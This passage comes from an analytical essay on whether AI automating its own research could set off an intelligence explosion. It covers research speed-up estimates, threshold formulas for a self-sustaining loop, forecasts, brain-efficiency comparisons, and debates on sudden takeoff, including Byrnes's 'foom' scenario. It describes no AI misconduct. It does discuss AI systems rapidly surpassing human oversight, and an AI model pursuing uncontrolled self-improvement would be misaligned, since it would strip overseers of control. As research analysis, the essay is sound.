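If this result carries over to laboratories' own research, it weakens the argument that chips will hold automated researchers back. In the constant-elasticity formula, it would raise the cap on research speed from 32-fold to about 74-fold. If the trend continued for another year, the cap would rise a further 16-fold. But eight tasks are a small sample, and researchers at the leading laboratories, who have worked with the same systems for years, might do better than recruited experts. Test tasks are also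 likely to be shorter and better defined than most research projects.

AI did much worse on the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues took from two unpublished papers. The agents tended to drop promising ideas after small tests, which is a failure of the kind of judgement that TasteVal measures.

The two studies may not conflict. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5, and on TasteVal's trend a few months make a large difference. The tasks also differ. In TasteVal, the researcher is given a problem and must make progress on it with limited compute. Writing a paper also requires deciding which result would be interesting and whether the evidence is strong enough to convince other experts. AI could be better than people at making progress on a given problem and still be poor at these judgments. Giving Opus 5.5 the unpublished papers' questions would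 show which explanation is right.

TasteVal is probably more relevant to the feedback loop than the unpublished papers are, because a laboratory that wants a more efficient training method can measure whether it has found one and doesn't need the result to make a good paper. The unpublished papers are a better guide to whether AI could find a new direction for the field.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

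Even a large speed-up doesn't imply that progress will keep accelerating. For that, each gain in capability has to add enough research productivity to bring the next gain sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much is enough, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if:

r × e × s > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is the proportional increase in research productivity from each additional index point, and s is the number of points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by one. They set r to 1 because they assume efficiency and research input both triple every year. They estimate s at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The threshold for e is then 1/6.5, or about 15%.

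Gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. With r at 1, ideas become harder to find by the same proportion, so the laboratory needs about 15% more research effort to keep up its pace. Progress accelerates if the new point adds more research effort than that.

They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by only about 9%, based on a fourfold gain spread over 16 points, so they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

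This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and newer estimates that cover more of the development process are higher. The next table shows how these estimates change the threshold if research input still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15.4% |
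| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

The estimate of 9% (8.7% before rounding) is far below the threshold in the first row, just below it in the second and above it in the third. So if the higher figures for efficiency are right, the loop could already have been strong enough when Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September 2026.

Other corrections reduce the estimate. Because experiments still need compute, a fourfold gain in people's productivity increases research effort by less than fourfold. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, so the increase is only about 2.1-fold, or roughly 5% per point, which is below all three thresholds. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. Finally, s comes from models trained with different amounts of compute. If better algorithms help less when training runs stop growing, s would be lower on a fixed supply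 of chips, and the threshold would be higher.

The more recent evidence mostly suggests that each point is becoming more valuable. If the increase from a fourfold to a 12-fold gain in the staff surveys is real, people's productivity tripled between the surveys, and research effort rose about 1.8-fold. The loop passed even the 15% threshold during that period if this took fewer than about four points on the index, and it passed the 7.3% threshold if it took fewer than about eight. But the surveys asked different questions in different ways, so the change between them is even less reliable than either number.

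Davidson reaches a similar view by examining each stage of the loop. METR's evidence convinced him that more capable models add much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether labour can speed up research without more compute, and only a little about how much progress a given amount of research brings. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely, but writes that it "still could go either way".

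We can therefore no longer rely on the September conclusion that the loop falls short of the threshold, but nobody has shown that it now passes. The most valuable missing number is how much more research a laboratory gets done when it replaces one model with the next. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this with a randomised trial in which some researchers use the newer model and others use the older one. They think tracking the loop's strength over time is perhaps the most important empirical task in this field.

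### Does the choice of scale decide the answer?

If AI is speeding up its own development, graphs of AI capability over time should bend upwards. Whether they do depends partly on how capability is measured.

Whether AI progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that models gain ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index every year. On a graph of the index, this is a straight line. With the slope of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten points correspond to about 4.7 times as much training compute, so the same progress is a steep exponential curve when plotted as equivalent training compute. Similarly, a time horizon with a constant doubling time is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an exponential curve on a linear one.

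Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore choose scales that make the same data look like a straight line or a curve, so neither shape is evidence about the feedback loop. A better test is to choose a scale on which progress was steady before AI contributed much to research, and check whether the line has become steeper since.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onwards. Three showed strong evidence of it: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability. A pair of straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine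 a precise growth rate.

The steeper line does not show why progress sped up. Reasoning models came from a new training method, and such a method can speed up progress whether people or machines invented it. Two straight lines also describe a change to a faster but constant pace, while an intelligence explosion requires a pace that keeps rising. Distinguishing the two takes several years of data or several generations of models.

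METR's analysis starts from the index, which avoids the crudest version of the problem, but its result still depends on the choice of scale. Its range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which determine how far apart two scores are. The lower end implies hardly any acceleration. This dependence on scale is the best objection to the published part of METR's evidence. The objection doesn't apply to direct evidence about research, such as how many experiments people run or how much compute each improvement takes, but most of what METR learned about these is not public.

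### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by Cunningham and colleagues. AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines algorithmic efficiency with training compute, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. METR estimates a doubling for Anthropic in 2026, with a tripling still possible. This estimate covers one company, not the whole field, but the acceleration came more than two years before the deadline, and the forecasts now look too low.

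Specialists were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he thought people inside the labs had already been describing the same thing.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. After METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

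Forecasts of how much AI research will be automated depend on the assumed shape of the curve. AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August. If the remaining human share keeps shrinking by the same proportion every five months, AI will do about 45% in January 2027. If automation instead follows an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points, AI will do about 92%. Two data points are too few to tell which curve is right, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

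In the most dramatic extrapolation, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive result is superintelligence within a year. Suppose the pace of progress doubles each time AI gains as much capability as one year used to bring. At today's doubled pace, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and so on, so all of them fit into one year. But if each doubling requires four times as much progress as the last, the next three take six months, one year and two years. Evidence that the pace has doubled once is compatible with both scenarios.

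The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

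Davidson accepts much of the case for earlier automation, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, because compute could become a bottleneck and the best algorithms may need larger training runs. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, a pace he thinks society could not handle.

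These forecasts are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz were all responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the true acceleration there is closer to 1.4 times than to 2 times, or if much of it came from additional research compute, all of these forecasters would have reason to forecast later dates.

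## What a new paradigm would have to change

Researchers have measured most of these limits in today's deep learning. A new paradigm could loosen them by reducing the resources needed for a given capability, slowing the rate at which ideas get harder to find, making research less dependent on a scarce input, or raising the ceiling on what software can achieve. One breakthrough could make more than one of these changes, but evidence for one change is not evidence for the others.

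### Four possible changes

Most people who hope for a new paradigm expect it to need fewer resources. If a new learning method could train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation, a three-month training run would take less than a day on the same chips and cost about a hundredth as much. That would ease shortages of computing power, time and money. If the new models also needed a hundredth of the computation to run, a laboratory could have 100 times as many AI researchers. But this gain would happen only once. If later ideas got harder to find as quickly as before, a feedback loop with r below one would still fade, though from a much higher level.

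A lower β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, would have a more lasting effect. If λ is 0.5, reducing β from 0.6 to 0.4 raises r from 0.83 to 1.25, so progress that was slowing down starts to accelerate, even if the new paradigm is no more efficient at first. A burst of early discoveries could easily be mistaken for a lower β, because a new field usually has plenty of easy ideas that speed up research at the start. β determines how quickly those ideas run out, and nobody can measure it before the paradigm exists.

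A new paradigm could also make research less dependent on a scarce input. For example, a good theory of learning might let researchers calculate whether a method will work instead of testing it. This would reduce the weight on compute in the constant-elasticity formula for compute and labour. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and the weight falls from one half to one tenth. With compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research input about 49-fold instead of sixfold, and the maximum increase from unlimited labour would be 100,000-fold instead of 32-fold.

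If data were the scarce input, the useful change would be a method that learns from few examples. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He expects future AI to learn new jobs this way, without anyone building special training for each one. Such AI would need far fewer paid experts and practice environments, though it would still have to wait for results that take years to appear.

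Finally, a new paradigm could raise the ceiling. Ord gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, which can be written as:

growth rate = k · (1 − A/M)

M is the highest level that A can reach, and k is the growth rate when A is far below M. When A is half of M, growth is half as fast as it would be without a ceiling, but when A is a hundredth of M, growth is only 1% slower. Raising a distant ceiling would therefore barely help a loop that is already slowing for other reasons. It matters more if progress is accelerating because, as Forethought notes, progress can then accelerate for longer and reach a higher top speed. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum speed at about 100 times the recent pace, which would mean effective training compute doubling roughly every day instead of every three months.

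### A hundredfold gain, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.5, β is 0.6 and efficiency is tripling every year. A breakthrough then makes AI 100 times as efficient and opens up a fresh stock of ideas, so the next doubling of efficiency is no harder to find than before.

The same chips now supply 100 times as much AI labour. Some of the researchers duplicate each other's work, so progress speeds up by a factor of 100^0.5, or ten. After that, as efficiency (A) rises, the growth rate changes in proportion to A^(0.5−0.6), or A^(−0.1). The feedback loop still slows, but its speed halves only after a further 1,000-fold gain in efficiency.

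This result depends on the fresh stock of ideas. If the laboratory had reached the same hundredfold gain through ordinary discoveries, using up the old stock, progress would be about 37% slower than at the start.

A shortage of experiments also affects the speed of progress. If experimental compute is fixed, ρ is −0.2, and labour and compute have equal weights, 100 times as much labour gives only about six times the research input. Progress then speeds up about 2.4 times instead of tenfold, and this speed halves after a further gain of just over fourfold.

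The next table shows how long a further 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would take under these assumptions.

| Change | Labour is the only limit | Experiments are limited too |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 9 years | 36 years |
| β falls to 0.4, with no immediate gain | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| Hundredfold gain with fresh ideas | 11 months | 23 years |

If labour is the only limit, the hundredfold gain is far more useful over this range than a lower β, although only the lower β makes progress accelerate. A breakthrough could therefore compress many years of progress into one without causing an intelligence explosion. If experiments are limited, the lower β is more useful, because it reduces the work needed to find each new idea, while the extra researchers spend much of their time waiting.

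### Would experiments get cheaper too?

The second column of the table assumes that a full-scale experiment needs as much compute after the breakthrough as before. But if the breakthrough cuts the compute needed for full-scale training by a factor of 100, it does the same for full-scale experiments. Labour and the number of experiments would then both grow 100-fold, and progress would again be ten times as fast. This is the main way a new paradigm could overcome the compute bottleneck without new chips.

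One counterargument is that developers would scale up the new method until compute was scarce again. So far, they have used more training compute every year even as algorithms became more efficient. If they responded to a hundredfold saving by scaling up their training runs by a factor of 100, they could run no more full-scale experiments than before.

They might also scale up only partway. If they made full-scale runs ten times as large as the breakthrough required, they could still run ten times as many full-scale experiments as before the breakthrough. With 100 times as much labour, research input would rise about 28-fold and progress would be about five times as fast. These estimates are slightly too high, because larger models also take more compute to run, which would leave fewer AI researchers.

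The counterargument is probably right about what companies would want to do, but a very fast period could still come first. Even with the chips already in place, a new full-scale training run might take three months. In the example, three months at the tenfold pace would bring an elevenfold gain in efficiency. A laboratory could also keep its models small if it cared more about finding the next improvement than about having the best product. If it did scale up, the larger models would be more capable and might be better researchers.

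The escape would work less well if the new method were scale-dependent, because small experiments would then show little of its advantage.

### The brain as evidence

Human learning is the best reason to think that a far more efficient way of learning exists. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Ten years of learning at that rate would take about 3 × 10^23 operations, and thirty years about 10^24.

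A training run of 10^26 operations, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, would be about 300 times as large as the ten-year human figure. Forethought's factor is 100,000. Applied to the ten-year figure, it implies a run of about 3 × 10^28 operations for the first AI at the level of top human experts. If laboratories can reach that level with much less computation, the comparison with the brain suggests less room for improvement than Forethought's version did.

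All of these figures are very uncertain. Carlsmith gives a probability of less than 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second. If it took 10^21, ten years of learning would require 3 × 10^29 operations, thousands of times more than a current training run, and the brain would be no evidence that learning can take less computation than it does now.

Byrnes, by contrast, guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run AI at human level and human speed, and could even train it from scratch with 1,000 times less computation than developers used to train language models in 2022. Training would take well below 3 × 10^23 operations. His guess rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and neuroscientists disagree about that. As he says himself, there are dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and none has produced a simulation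 with practical uses.

The evidence that people need less data is stronger. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that a person learns from about 200 million tokens of language, while a large model may train on 30 trillion. That is a 150,000-fold difference, though they describe the overall gap in data efficiency as millionfold. The count leaves out everything people see and hear. But people born blind receive far less sensory data and are no less intelligent, so images probably don't explain most of the gap.

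Vegesna and colleagues suspect that today's networks are too small. If each connection between neurons counts as a weight, the brain has about 100 trillion weights, or 500,000 for every token it learns from. Developers often aim for the opposite ratio, about 20 tokens for every weight, following DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The researchers trained networks on small, fixed collections of text, repeating each collection several times, and measured how the best network size changed as they added computation. They also averaged the predictions of several versions of each network, which reduces errors. Larger networks kept helping, as long as training also limited the size of their weights more strongly.

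Extrapolated to five trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, their results imply using about 7,000 times as many weights as the Chinchilla rule. This is a very long extrapolation, since they report testing their training settings at only 16 times the computation used to fit them. The method also saves data by using much more computation, since 10^29 operations is a thousand times as many as a run of 10^26 uses. It would help a laboratory that had plenty of chips but was short of text, though a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might not be able to use it at all.

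The brain seems to save both data and computation. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a network with 100 trillion weights on a single pass through 200 million tokens would take about 10^23 operations, close to the lifetime estimate for a person. Laboratories could easily run this much computation, but with today's methods the network would learn very little from a single pass. AI still lacks a procedure that learns as much from each example as people do, and making networks as large as the brain would not provide one.

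Energy use is the most quoted comparison between brains and AI, but perhaps the least useful, because some of the difference comes from the physical design of neurons and chips. A new algorithm running on the same chips could not remove that part. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the computers that train large AI models use tens of millions, according to Foxxe Labs. In thirty years, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which a 20-megawatt data centre uses in 16 minutes.

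In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) argues that evolution produced higher intelligence by reorganising brains as well as enlarging them. In nine of ten mammal species, the density of the channels that carry electrical signals in the cortex follows a common rule. Human neurons are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack interprets this as a way to save energy for long-distance connections. If this is right, reorganisation can bring a new level of ability without a proportional increase in energy use. But the change Wack describes is in physical wiring, so it is better evidence for new hardware than for new software.

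Developers might not need to match the brain's energy efficiency. In a reply to the forum post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, Byrnes notes that even if a computer running a brain-like algorithm used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. Each AI worker would then use 200 kilowatts. One would be affordable, but a million would need 200 gigawatts, several times what all AI uses now. Energy would therefore still matter if an explosion depended on enormous numbers of AI workers.

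### What evolution contributed

A common objection is that a person's lifetime is only the last stage of training. A contributor to the forum discussion *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency?* suggests that evolution may have done most of the optimising of the brain, so that learning within a lifetime is more like fine-tuning an already trained model than training one from scratch. If so, comparing a childhood with a full training run would be misleading.

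Byrnes replies that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth at most two bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has 100 trillion connections, so this is about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like the weights of a trained network. People must mostly inherit a general plan, including a procedure for learning and some preferences about what to learn first. Byrnes also argues that people used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which helped our ancestors on the savannah, so the design can't consist mainly of specialised inherited skills.

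The genome argument is convincing about knowledge but less so about the learning procedure. A few megabytes of well-chosen instructions could save an enormous amount of learning, and evolution may have needed a vast search to find them. But a laboratory that discovered an equally good procedure could use it in every later training run without repeating the search, so the resources needed for a given capability could still fall sharply. The objection is mainly a reason to expect that finding the new paradigm will take a long or expensive search.

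Ajeya Cotra has raised a different doubt about using a human lifetime to estimate how much computation training needs. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, quotes her point that this method implies a substantial chance that someone could have trained transformative AI with less computation than the largest training run of 2019, which used about 10^23 operations. This was so even though her central estimate allowed for about 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. She was sceptical of the method because nobody had trained such an AI.

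Byrnes answers that the brain uses a fundamentally different learning algorithm, so there is no reason to expect deep learning to match it with the same resources. This is a fair reply, since enough chips don't help without the right algorithm. But it also limits what we can infer from the brain. The brain is good evidence that general learning is possible with modest resources, but researchers have failed to reproduce it after decades of work, which suggests that the algorithm is hard to find.

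### How far software could go

AI could become more efficient at learning than the human brain. In a study for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI research is fully automated, software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reached effective limits. That would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, which they put at roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. A gain of 10^13, towards the upper end of the range, would consist of a factor of 100,000 to match human learning and a further factor of 100 million beyond it.

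They combined this range with estimates of r and of the initial speed-up from automation, then simulated many possible explosions. They found about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. Even the lowest ceiling they considered leaves room for six years of progress, so it would not prevent a three-year jump, but the ceiling matters more for the most extreme outcomes.

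The evidence for the ceiling is thin. Davidson says he and his colleagues interviewed people about how efficiency could exceed the brain's and by how much, then had others review the answers. He calls the results especially speculative. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed it should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The ceiling could equally be lower than they assumed.

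James Tillman of Forethought doubts the part of the estimate that relies on Chinchilla's scaling laws. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that they are mainly useful for deciding how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per weight implies that the human brain is far too large for the data it learns from, and that a much smaller brain that learned for much longer should make better use of the same compute. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

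A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person has about 86 billion. It is hard to believe that a brain as small as a honeybee's could do science, however long it studied. This implausible result shows how far the calculation has moved from the Transformers on which DeepMind measured the scaling law, though it doesn't prove the calculation wrong. Vegesna and colleagues' fitted law, which favours vastly larger networks when data is fixed, is direct evidence that the rule changes with the circumstances. If the brain learns by a different algorithm, as Byrnes believes, Chinchilla's rule may be no guide to improving on it.

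Tillman's objection most weakens the case for the factor of 100 million beyond the brain's efficiency, for which there is no working example. Gains up to the brain's level have better support. If human learning takes 3 × 10^23 operations and an AI of similar ability takes 10^26, software could still become about 300 times more efficient before it matched the brain. At a threefold gain each year, that would take about five years, and at ten times that pace, about six months.

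## Whether a new paradigm could come suddenly

Steven Byrnes expects a new paradigm to take AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most about two years, and possibly within a week. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks a small group with a few chips could build it. If he is right, many of today's resource limits could quickly stop mattering, and no one would be able to predict this from trends in language models. Some of his critics agree that much better ways of learning exist, but expect the first versions to be weak, expensive and fairly easy to notice.

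### Byrnes's argument

*Foom & Doom 1* argues from three premises: a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered, it needs very little computing power, and getting from its first impressive version to superintelligence takes little research.

Byrnes's case for an undiscovered core starts with a limit he sees in language models. People can build a company from nothing to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help from another species. He believes language models will never do this without human help, however much developers train them. Some algorithm can do it, because brains do. He thinks the most important part of that algorithm runs in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards the cortex as more or less a single, fairly simple learning algorithm.

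One commenter objected that AI may already have found this core, quoting Beren Millidge's claim that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several alternatives to the Transformer match it without clearly beating it. But these alternatives usually learn from the same kind of text by the same small adjustments, so they may share a weakness. People can learn from far less data, which is decent evidence that something is still missing.

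Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip would provide enough computing power. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips and to train a system from scratch to adult human ability in a couple of weeks. He notes that different learning methods, such as LSTMs and Transformers, can need very different amounts of computation. This shows only that the next method could need much less.

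Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once the new method does anything impressive, 0–30 person-years of research will be enough to reach superintelligence. Language models learned to be useful by imitating human writing, which gave them impressive abilities early. Byrnes's AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Few people would pay attention until it had mastered language and could do intellectual work that language models can't. He can't think of anything that would block superintelligence without also blocking this earlier step.

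After that, developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn. Developers who got stuck could look for tricks in perhaps 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the basic algorithm.

### A jump without self-improvement

Byrnes's argument does not need AI to do any research. He uses a rough formula from Nick Bostrom:

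rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who forecast fast progress with language models usually assume recalcitrance is high and rising, but automated research makes effort rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low in the new paradigm, so ordinary effort will be enough for fast progress.

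According to Byrnes, getting from the first AI that seems relevant to human-level intelligence to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research in the *AI 2027* scenario. A thousand people would need thousands of years to do that much work, so a fast transition requires a huge AI workforce. But if only 30 person-years of research remain, 15 people could finish in two years.

Such a jump would not be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because AI research by AI would not drive it. It also would not depend on whether r, the return to research, is above one. Byrnes expects the new AI to become good at AI research on the way, but he thinks this would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

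### Would weaker versions come first?

In a reply under the post, Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers will have worse versions of the new method before they have a complete one. They can partly make up for an inefficient method with more computation, so it should first become useful on large clusters. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

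Developers might also combine an unfinished version with language models. Greenblatt notes that basically all paradigms allow some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. A clever person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to produce the same remark in the same situation. Byrnes thinks this reflex would hinder understanding. Greenblatt replies that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, whether or not the brain's algorithm uses it directly. Greenblatt's view is more plausible here, because developers would have strong reasons to try many combinations.

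AlphaZero also supports Byrnes less than it first appears to. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If a human-level system needed only ten chips, a 300-fold increase would require 3,000, which a large laboratory could easily spare. If it needed 10^26 operations, the same increase would require 3 × 10^28. A laboratory that quadrupled its computing power every year would take about four years to achieve a 300-fold increase. A very short transition therefore depends heavily on Byrnes's guess about computing power.

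Another commenter argued that evolution improves animals through small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, build a clumsy or very expensive AI, and then need years to find the rest. A third commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was added.

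Byrnes answers that a half-finished version of the new paradigm would do nothing that language models can't already do, so most of the research would be over before anyone was impressed. This explains why people might overlook the early work, but it doesn't show that the remaining research would be quick. If superintelligence takes 20 innovations, the first 12 might be enough to overtake language models at something important, leaving eight to find.

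### Why has nobody found it yet?

AI companies have spent enormous sums looking for better methods, so we might expect someone to have found a much better one if it existed. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit, but he lists ideas that arguably could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A simple learning algorithm might take a long time to find, just as a short proof can.

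The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison than the suitcase, because many mathematicians have tried to prove it, while few people were working on luggage.

Researchers outside the largest companies may also have lacked the chips to test many unusual methods properly, though this explanation fits badly with Byrnes's own figures. A commenter estimated in 2025 that training with 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. But Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Many research groups could afford that years ago, so a requirement this low makes it more surprising that nobody has found the method.

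Greenblatt treats the massive investment in AI as roughly two-to-one evidence for gradual progress. Someone who had thought a sudden jump and a gradual transition equally likely would then put the chance of a sudden jump at one third. The evidence is weaker against Byrnes's version of a sudden jump, because he expects language models to be cheap and widespread before the new paradigm arrives. Investment in language models does not show that investors would also notice their replacement early.

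Greenblatt gave only about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in less than two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He thought smaller jumps were more likely, and put the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. These are one person's judgements, but they show how much the answer depends on what counts as sudden. A two-year jump would be very important even if it happened in a huge data centre and fell far short of superintelligence.

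### A few deep insights or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2008. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. He compared it with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build rapidly improving tools. Engelbart's team showed a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team was far ahead of its time, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few big ones.

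Yudkowsky replied that AI could feed its results back into its own design much more directly than Engelbart's team could. This difference is real but matters less to Byrnes's argument, in which most of the jump happens before AI takes over the research.

After debating Yudkowsky again in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a few insights each bring a huge gain, the first team to find one could use its better AI to find the next and leave everyone else behind. If progress comes from many small insights, a single team can't get far without the others.

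Yudkowsky cited the gap between people and chimpanzees as evidence for large insights. Hanson attributed that gap to culture and language, which let people accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky also cited the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental task to be good at others. Hanson thought this might reflect something as general as brain chemistry, rather than a special design in clever people's brains. He added that most of the economic value of innovation comes from small improvements, and that AI had mostly succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

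The rise of language models gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The Transformer is a fairly simple design that works for a wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But it needed vast amounts of text and computing power, which fits Hanson's prediction that the abilities of advanced AI would come mainly from knowledge and computation.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself, have made training only about ten times as efficient. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, methods for handling longer texts, and tuning for particular hardware.

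Byrnes concludes that researchers tend to get close to the best version of a method fairly quickly. He thinks brain-like AI would improve even faster, since it would not depend on carefully prepared data and its experiments would take few resources. He admits that the comparison is not strong evidence. The comparison is also consistent with a slower transition, because the tenfold gain took a large research field about seven years. Greenblatt says that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, but developing it took many years of research.

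### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the gradualist side after Hanson. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through a huge boom before the most extreme changes. Even so, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

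His main reason is that if someone can build a very useful machine, someone could probably have built a slightly less useful one earlier. AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. This has held for language models so far. In 2026 they were helping with AI research while people still made many of the important decisions. We can't infer from this whether a different paradigm would also pass through a long mediocre stage.

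Yudkowsky answers that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging the wings of an existing one. He also points out that human brains have only about four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, yet people built cities and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave a simple improvement undiscovered for millions of years. He argues that AI companies should find such improvements sooner because they are looking for useful abilities.

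Christiano's reply is convincing for improvements that companies can already foresee, but less so if every small step towards a new paradigm gives worse results than a well-developed language model. A company that wants better products next year then has a good reason to abandon the new approach.

Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, researchers might publish a minor paper, but in the year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

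### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured how many years of expected progress a new invention delivered at once.

Grace (2020) summarises the results for 38 trends, in which ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends. The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because the team chose many of the trends after people suggested they might contain a jump. Large jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the trends.

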